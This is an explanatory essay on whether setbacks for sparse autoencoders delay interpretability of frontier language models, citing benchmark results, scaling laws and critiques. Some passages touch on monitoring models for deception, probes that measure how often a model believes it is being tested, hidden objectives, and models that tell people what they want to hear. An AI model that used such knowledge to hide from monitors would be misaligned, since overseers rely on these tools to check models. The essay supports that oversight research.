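# Do the setbacks of sparse autoencoders put an understanding of frontier AI models further off?

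## What were sparse autoencoders meant to do, and what counts as understanding a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers design the training process for a language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, but they do not write the procedures it learns, which emerge as training adjusts billions of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all these numbers and still have little idea why it politely refuses one request and writes a working program for another. From 2023, the field's main hope for explaining such behavior was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, each of which a person can ideally name. From 2024, SAEs did worse than simpler methods in a series of tests, and researchers now disagree about whether an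 understanding of the most capable ("frontier") models is further off. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the meaning of "understanding", which people use for achievements of very different difficulty.

### From neurons to directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer contains a block of neurons, simple units that take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it on if it is large enough. Training sets the weights. Activations are the values of the residual stream and the neurons as the model processes a particular text, and they change with every token.

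The obvious approach of reading a language model one neuron at a time mostly failed, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns almost nothing from knowing that it is active.

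The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in a very small network. They trained it to compress five inputs into two numbers ($h = Wx$) and then recover the original five ($x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU turns every negative number into zero). When the inputs were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was absent most of the time, it stored the others too, representing the inputs as arrows pointing in different directions on the same plane. The arrows are not at right angles, so when one input is present the others seem faintly present too. But rare inputs seldom occur together, and the ReLU filters out much of this noise. A space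 of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many arrows that are almost at right angles to one another.

On this picture, researchers look for directions in the space of activations, and a neuron is just one of many such directions. A "feature" is a direction or unit in a decomposition that is meant to stand for one concept, though it may not. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of the term and committed to none. Bricken and colleagues did not take a position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The toy network shows that superposition can occur, but not how much of it there is in large models, and later evidence has reopened that question.

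Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, even when only one could be active at a time. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but gives equal probability to three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss. The remaining option was to leave the model unchanged and learn the directions afterwards.

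### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to output the same vector, by way of a much longer list of numbers that is nearly all zeros. It has two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature:

$$x' = W_{dec}\,f + c$$

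The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary. There are more of them than $x$ has entries, often many times more. Training adjusts both sets of weights, and the offsets $b$ and $c$, to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert$$

The squared term punishes bad copies. The sum punishes the use of many features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. (The factor $\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert$, the length of a feature's direction, closes a loophole: without it the network could dodge the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and the direction long.)

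This invented example has four activations and a dictionary of five directions. The text is a line from a travel blog about cycling over the Golden Gate Bridge, and the activation vector is $x = (11, 10, 4, 4)$. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every direction has length 1, and $c$ is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Offset b | Activation f | Contribution to x′ |
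|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 14.6 | −4.6 | 10 | (6, 8, 0, 0) |
| San Francisco | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 9.2 | −4.2 | 5 | (0, 3, 4, 0) |
| travel writing | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 11.2 | −6.2 | 5 | (4, 0, 0, 3) |
| Korean text | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5.6 | −6.0 | 0 | none |
| contract law | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0 | none |

The three active features add up to $x' = (10, 11, 4, 3)$. The reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the decomposition fails to reproduce, is $(1, -1, 0, 1)$. Its squared length is 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the loss on this token is 3 + 2 = 5.

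"Korean text" scored 5.6 before the offset, although the blog post contains no Korean. Superposition predicts this interference, and the offset and the ReLU remove it. The names in the left-hand column play no part in training. A person or another language model labels each feature after looking at the passages on which it is most active, and the label can be wrong. The training objective is also only a stand-in for finding meaningful features. With $\lambda$ near zero, an SAE could copy $x$ almost perfectly using many meaningless directions, while with $\lambda$ high, the features are few and the remainder grows. Nobody had a principled way to choose $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, found nothing satisfactory, and instead used several measurements and read the features by eye.

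### The two results that made the method's name

*Towards Monosemanticity*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, about the simplest that nobody could yet explain. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of those neurons' activations and closely examined one dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mix of non-English languages, so a search through the neurons would have missed the feature. A rater also scored a sample of neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 0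 for neurons and 12 for features, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently developed the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the work from a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of bugs in computer code.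 Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model continue as if a real bug were absent. These interventions are the paper's best evidence because they show that the features affect the model's output and do not merely correlate with topics in the text.

The same paper also reports what the dictionaries missed. They explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, a far larger remainder than in the worked example. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model.

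### Why a good dictionary would have sped up everything else

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. With language models, researchers were stuck on the first step, and sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to do it automatically. With the resulting dictionary of features, researchers could start tracing circuits, the chains in which some features cause others and finally the output. Auditors could search the dictionary for features related to deception or sabotage, and a monitor could watch those features while the model was in use.

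Researchers already had ways to do some of this. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one labelled property. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the simplest version with an imaginary AI of three neurons. The researcher averages its activations over many texts about cats, gets something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and checks how closely new activations point in the same direction. A steering vector is a similar direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour towards the concept. Both methods need a set of examples for every concept, so they work only for concepts that somebody has thought to look for.

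An SAE, by contrast, would take a lot of computation to train, but only once, and would then supply millions of directions, including ones nobody had thought of. Templeton and colleagues mention a feature for inner conflict that turned up in an example of deception, where they would not have predicted it. In a small comparison, they also built probes from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature, by subtracting one set of activations from another. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most of them failed to steer the model. But a handful of examples is a hard test for a probe. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that it "remains to be seen" whether the advantage would matter in practice.

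The larger hope was for what the paper calls a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that behaves well in training will keep behaving well once people use it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs "a valuable tool". That is much less than people had hoped for, and how much less depends on what they wanted from SAEs.

### Three standards of understanding

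Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The definition accepts either one, so it combines three standards that are better kept separate: a full account of the model's computation, a correct account of why the model did one particular thing, and reliable detection of a class of problems.

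Elhage and colleagues had a full account in mind when they explained why superposition mattered for safety. They wanted grounds for saying that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, and such a claim has to cover everything the model can do. If researchers could list every feature, they could check the whole list, and might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Any model that knows about the world will represent deception somewhere, so the check would have to show that deception features play no part in certain circuits. An explanation meets this standard if it is faithful (it describes what the model really computes) and complete (it accounts for all, or nearly all, of the computation). People call the programme that aims at this standard ambitious interpretability. Even for the one-layer model, the explanation fell well short. Replacing the neurons' real activations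 with the 4,096-feature reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement those neurons made to the model's predictions. A dictionary 32 times larger kept 94.5%, and Bricken and colleagues expected each further gain to need more and more features.

Explaining a single output is a much smaller task. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels". They then switched off the active features one at a time to see which ones favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effects represented wanting to be alone and sadness, which suggests that the model had already inferred an emotion from the remark. Such an explanation has to be faithful to what the model did on that prompt, but it can leave nearly all of the model undescribed, and it doesn't guarantee that the model would process a differently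 worded prompt in the same way.

A probe that flags deceptive answers with a known error rate meets the standard of reliable detection, even if nobody can explain how the model produces those answers. Reliability is hard to achieve because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a probe depends on the examples used to build it, and a model may represent one concept along several directions when the examples captured only some of them. Still, developers already use such probes. Anthropic built one to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos represented its situation as a test, and it gave a rate of between 8% and 17%. Much of what researchers call pragmatic interpretability aims at reliable detection. They judge this work on model internals by its results on concrete safety tasks.

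A full account of a model would in principle also let anyone able to read it explain single acts and build detectors. But a thousand correct explanations of single prompts do not justify a claim about every prompt, and the makers of a good detector may learn nothing from it about the model's mechanism.

"Timelines" in this debate therefore means, for each of the three standards, the time until researchers meet it for the models then at the frontier. Because the frontier keeps moving, meeting a standard for Claude 3 Sonnet would not count. A setback can also delay one standard more than another. If dictionaries turn out to be a dead end, the full account may be delayed by many years, while the timeline for detection with probes, which never depended on a dictionary, would stay about the same.

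## What did the negative results show?

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's dictionary against, so researchers have tested SAEs in two indirect ways. Some gave an SAE a practical task and compared it with a method that needs less compute. Others checked whether the features are really parts of the model, or whether SAEs would produce equally convincing features from a model that had learned nothing. SAEs mostly did badly on both kinds of test. A bad result on a practical task means people have a better tool for that task. Evidence that the features aren't real is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a full account of a model, because the dictionary was supposed to list the model's parts.

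### Detecting a concept that somebody has already named

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on a task where they had expected SAEs to have an advantage. The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, whether a user's request was harmful. Some of the harmful prompts in the training data came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a nasty passage. The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

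A linear probe can use all the thousands of numbers in an activation, so it might fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Classifiers built on SAE features were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts unlike those in their training data. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

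The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind and by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. So the SAE failed to reproduce some information that the probe needed to generalise.

A test of one concept in one model is weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets, with questions that ranged from whether a name belongs to a basketball player to whether one sentence follows logically from another. They asked whether a practitioner who picks the best of five ordinary kinds of classifier, by testing them on held-back data, would do better with SAE probes as an extra option. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the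 average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, flipped up to half the labels at random, and tested on data unlike the training data. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

In one test, an SAE feature recognised sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. They then gave the SAE the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did work across languages, so readers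 can't tell from a label alone whether a feature will.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why a team at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, as in Anthropic's experiment, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still limited to a single token. Once the researchers gave them a sensible way to use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

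### Steering a model and removing knowledge from it

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), covers both detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts, which the team drew from the labels of existing SAE features, so in one respect SAEs were playing at home. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. For steering, another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. These are the averages over two sizes of Gemma 2:

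| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method for learning one direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
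| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two SAE rows differ greatly on detection. The usual way to find a feature is to search the labels, and features found that way did poorly. When the team instead used 144 labelled examples per concept to pick the best feature, the score rose to 0.917. So the dictionaries often contained a suitable feature under a bad label, and Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels partly explain the poor result. However, counting words did about as well, and subtracting two averages, which also uses labelled examples, did better than either.

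In AxBench's steering tests, SAEs beat the linear probe but did worse than most of the serious alternatives, and choosing the feature with labelled examples didn't help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were at fault here too. They relabelled features using the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA result, although plain prompting still did better. This reverses much of the AxBench verdict on steering. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features that best matched some tag. Their result shows that a dictionary contains directions that steer well, but not whether it contains one for the concept a developer needs. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful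 in products than in research.

A related hope was that developers could delete dangerous knowledge by turning off the right features. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on biology questions related to weapons in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. Setting the features to zero didn't work, so they had to use negative values instead. Changing a single feature this way removed some of the knowledge with few side effects. Removing several topics at once caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing method based on further training.

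### Did these experiments test SAEs or something broader?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's reading of its own result in the comments under the post. Even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a probe on a few of those concepts to generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which is "not fundamentally a claim about SAEs". If they don't, that is a limit on interpretable classifiers in general.

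Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons. He said that several other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, that SAEs had many known defects, and that the successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He would have been happy with an SAE probe that came a close second, but he thought a large gap meant that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the model had no such concept or because the SAE was bad.

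Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point in the post, writing that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model and that it depends on what the people who labelled the data considered harmful. Another commenter went further, suggesting that the model might have its own notion, "schmarmful intent", which nearly coincides with the human one. An SAE that found this notion would describe the model correctly but still do worse than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter proposed testing whether features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

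I think Marks's objection succeeds against the probes built from a few features.

This objection does not apply to the experiment with the reconstructed activations. The probe there was an ordinary linear one, free to use any direction, and it still did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the loss is a fault of the SAE. The objection also does not apply to the French "living room" result, which concerns a particular feature and its label and does not depend on one's view of interpretable classifiers.

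The objection isn't much comfort to the field either. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never look at the direction it found. When such a probe performs best, he wrote, researchers should usually conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they had thought. That is different from concluding that understanding is further off, and it is good news for reliable detection. A probe that takes little compute and needs no dictionary scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, and Smith and colleagues expected that developers could use such probes immediately to monitor frontier models. However, the experiment had thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests, and nobody has a comparable collection of a model's own hidden intentions.

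None of the practical tests involved explaining why a model gave a particular answer, so they provide little evidence about the standard of explaining a single output. They are relevant to a full account only indirectly, through Nanda's argument that a good list of parts should have been more useful in these tests.

### Are the features parts of the model?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the features more directly. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. The resulting models have learned nothing and produce gibberish. They then trained SAEs on these models' activations and scored the features with the standard automated method, in which a language model labels each feature and then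 uses the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier check that Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model passed. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method does not rate everything highly. They suspect that the scores largely reflect the text. Most words and topics are absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve this sparse pattern, so that an SAE can recover it in later layers.

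Heap and colleagues also found a difference, though, in how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models features in every layer responded to only one or a few. So SAEs do find something extra in trained models, but the usual score doesn't measure it. A feature with a clear, accurate label may still reflect patterns in English rather than anything the model learned.

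The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built the activations from them, with 20 directions active at a time on average. This matches the theory's description of superposition. They then trained four popular types of SAE on these activations, setting the dictionary size and the number of active features to the correct values.

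When all the directions were equally common, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common directions were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones.

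An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, which means the share of variance that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained doesn't show how many of their features are real. The bias towards common directions is also a problem for safety, because an auditor looking for something the model rarely does would be searching for the kind of feature that SAEs tend to miss. But real features are not independent random directions, so the percentages themselves don't apply to language models.

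For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with crippled ones. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but had to stay close to their random starting points. The results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model were:

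| Measure | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well as the normal one on automated labelling, at 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features, which they describe as a criticism of the measures and not a judgement of SAEs.

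Even that conclusion needs some care, because no single crippled SAE matches the normal one on every row, and the headline comparison takes the best of the three each time. Across all the models and layers, the normal SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). That still allows a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point, which is a strong resemblance in 2,304 dimensions. The fully random versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and usually somewhat worse at the rest. Still, the measure looks weak when a random dictionary gets 0.69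 and a trained one gets 0.72.

Other evidence is more favorable to SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed features and works out what SAEs should then do. An SAE too small to hold every feature should find the most common ones first, and a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. This is roughly what happened in the artificial data with common and rare directions. If the theory is right, features should also recur from one SAE to another. About 70% of the features in SAEs with around 4,000 features reappeared in every larger SAE the team trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, whereas principal component analysis, an older statistical method, mostly produced no shared features.

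Features that recur are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. They could still reflect the structure of language more than the workings of the model, as the results from random networks suggested they might. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also used embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search rather than generating text, so the result may not hold for a chatbot.

Doubts about SAE features matter most for the goal of fully describing a model. Marks wrote that he had not appreciated how many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and highly accurate description of the model. He agreed that these people "probably do have a big update to make". The doubts also affect explanations of single outputs that are built from SAE features, but researchers can test those explanations by switching the features off and seeing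 whether the answer changes. A probe that works on new data still works even if its direction isn't one of the model's true parts.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher already knows which concept to look for or change. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is why SAEs did worse than other methods. An SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation, and there are many good ways to act on a concept one can already name. They recommend SAEs for questions whose answer is a concept, such as which properties of a headline predict that people will click on it. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE can produce a list of candidates, such as protest, economic inequality or "how to" instructions, and the researcher can then check which of them go with more clicks.

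During the DeepMind team's negative experiment, an SAE helped expose flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of the data responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed this and similar flaws before running the comparison, and doubted that they would have noticed them with linear probes alone. The linear probe's near-perfect score therefore depended partly on data that the SAE had helped to clean.

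It is less clear how far SAEs outperform other methods at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences and that often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the votes contradicted a quarter of the labels. But an ordinary classifier led the researchers to the same mislabelled sentences. They still saw an advantage in SAEs, which can bring up several separate patterns where a classifier gives one. Marks reported that ordinary semantic search was also a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective.

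Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on all the available data. In earlier work, he and his colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. They identified gender-related SAE features by eye and removed them from the classifier, without using any labels for gender. Somebody later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still thinks few other methods could solve the general problem.

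Researchers still use SAEs for this sort of exploration. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its researchers usually start with a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features were active, and then use those features to monitor other conversations or trace the behaviour's causes. But even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of them about syntax or particular words. Fellows at the company therefore averaged the activations over each turn (one message from the user or the model) and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a chatbot wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features of a normal SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

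A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% correct against 95% for normal features, because normal features often preserve the exact words. Both tests compare one kind of SAE with another, so they don't show whether an auditor would learn more from either kind than from a language model's summary of the conversation.

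## Would larger or better dictionaries close the gap?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the dictionaries behind these results were too small or badly trained. If they were too small, more computing power can make up the lost time. If they were badly trained, somebody has to find a better training method. But if activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, no SAE will describe them fully.

### How the error falls as a dictionary grows

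Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. They measured an SAE's error as the share of the variance in the activations that it leaves unexplained, and found that the error follows a regular curve:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-a(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active on each token. The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second, the irreducible term, depends only on $k$. For 128 active features, the published constants give $A$ ≈ 2.14, $a$ ≈ 0.22 and $B$ ≈ 0.177, and so these errors:

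| Features in the dictionary | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.101 | 0.177 | 0.278 |
| 16 million | 0.055 | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| 256 million | 0.030 | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| 4 billion | 0.016 | 0.177 | 0.193 |

The largest SAE the team trained had 16 million features, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Each sixteenfold increase in size removes a little under half of the reducible error. The number of training tokens an SAE needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so an SAE 16 times the size needs about six times as many tokens, and each token takes about 16 times as much compute to process. Going from 0.232 to 0.207 would therefore take roughly a hundred times the compute.

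Allowing more active features (a larger $k$) lowers the irreducible term, to about 0.16 at $k = 512$. But the curve holds only for small $k$, and a large $k$ brings back the problem of meaningless directions.

The irreducible error might not matter. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, which would not need explaining. They also measured how much the whole error affects the model by running GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations at one layer. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

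So some of what the SAE misses matters a good deal, though the experiment doesn't show whether the damage comes from the reducible or the irreducible part. The team also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly with SAE size in larger models. Both findings make it less likely that scaling SAEs will close the gap for frontier models.

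### What the dictionaries leave out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They tried to predict each token's error vector from the original activation using only weighted sums, and could predict about half of the error. That half probably consists largely of ordinary directions that the dictionary lacks, so a larger dictionary could pick them up.

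The other half, which they call nonlinear error, looks harder to remove. It stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models as the dictionaries grew more than tenfold, with the number of active features held fixed. It fell somewhat in the other layers they examined, where they had fewer SAEs to compare. They also replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of dictionary features. This cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of nonlinear error.

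The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

A full account of a model would need to work at every layer at once, and small errors compound from layer to layer. Suppose each layer's SAE preserves 98% of the information later layers need in a model with 42 layers, like the larger Gemma 2 model. About 96% (0.98 × 0.98) would be left after two layers, but only 43% after all 42. Each SAE would have to preserve about 99.9% for 95% to be left at the end. These figures assume that each layer loses another 2% of what remains, or 0.1% in the last case. The total loss would be smaller if successive SAEs missed the same information, and larger if later layers amplified the errors.

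### Features that are not straight lines

Some concepts aren't represented by a single fixed direction. Engels and other co-authors had earlier found that language models represent the days of the week, for example, as a circle.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. A single angle describes each point, but the SAEs kept lowering their loss by adding dozens of directions, each covering a shorter arc. In an SAE trained on a language model, this "tiling" could use up dictionary entries that would otherwise go to rare features.

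Their mathematical model assumes that training assigns each new dictionary entry to the feature where it lowers the loss most. Suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a curved feature with $n$ entries falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If all features are curved and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found by a dictionary of $N$ entries grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. The exponent is below 1, so the number of features found per entry shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. Even one very common curved feature can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation with a single such feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

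Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste entries this way. They do give a reason for optimism. The SAEs soon stopped tiling when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong.

Curvature in the activations may also explain part of the irreducible error. A few active directions span a flat sheet, which can touch a curved surface at a point but departs from it further away. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea on 844 public SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Layers whose activations formed a more curved, higher-dimensional shape gained less from larger dictionaries, and curvature and dimension predicted the gains better than a layer's position in the model did.

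Curvature and dimension rise together in real models, so the team also built 150 artificial surfaces to vary the two separately. Dimension mainly determined how quickly the error fell, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

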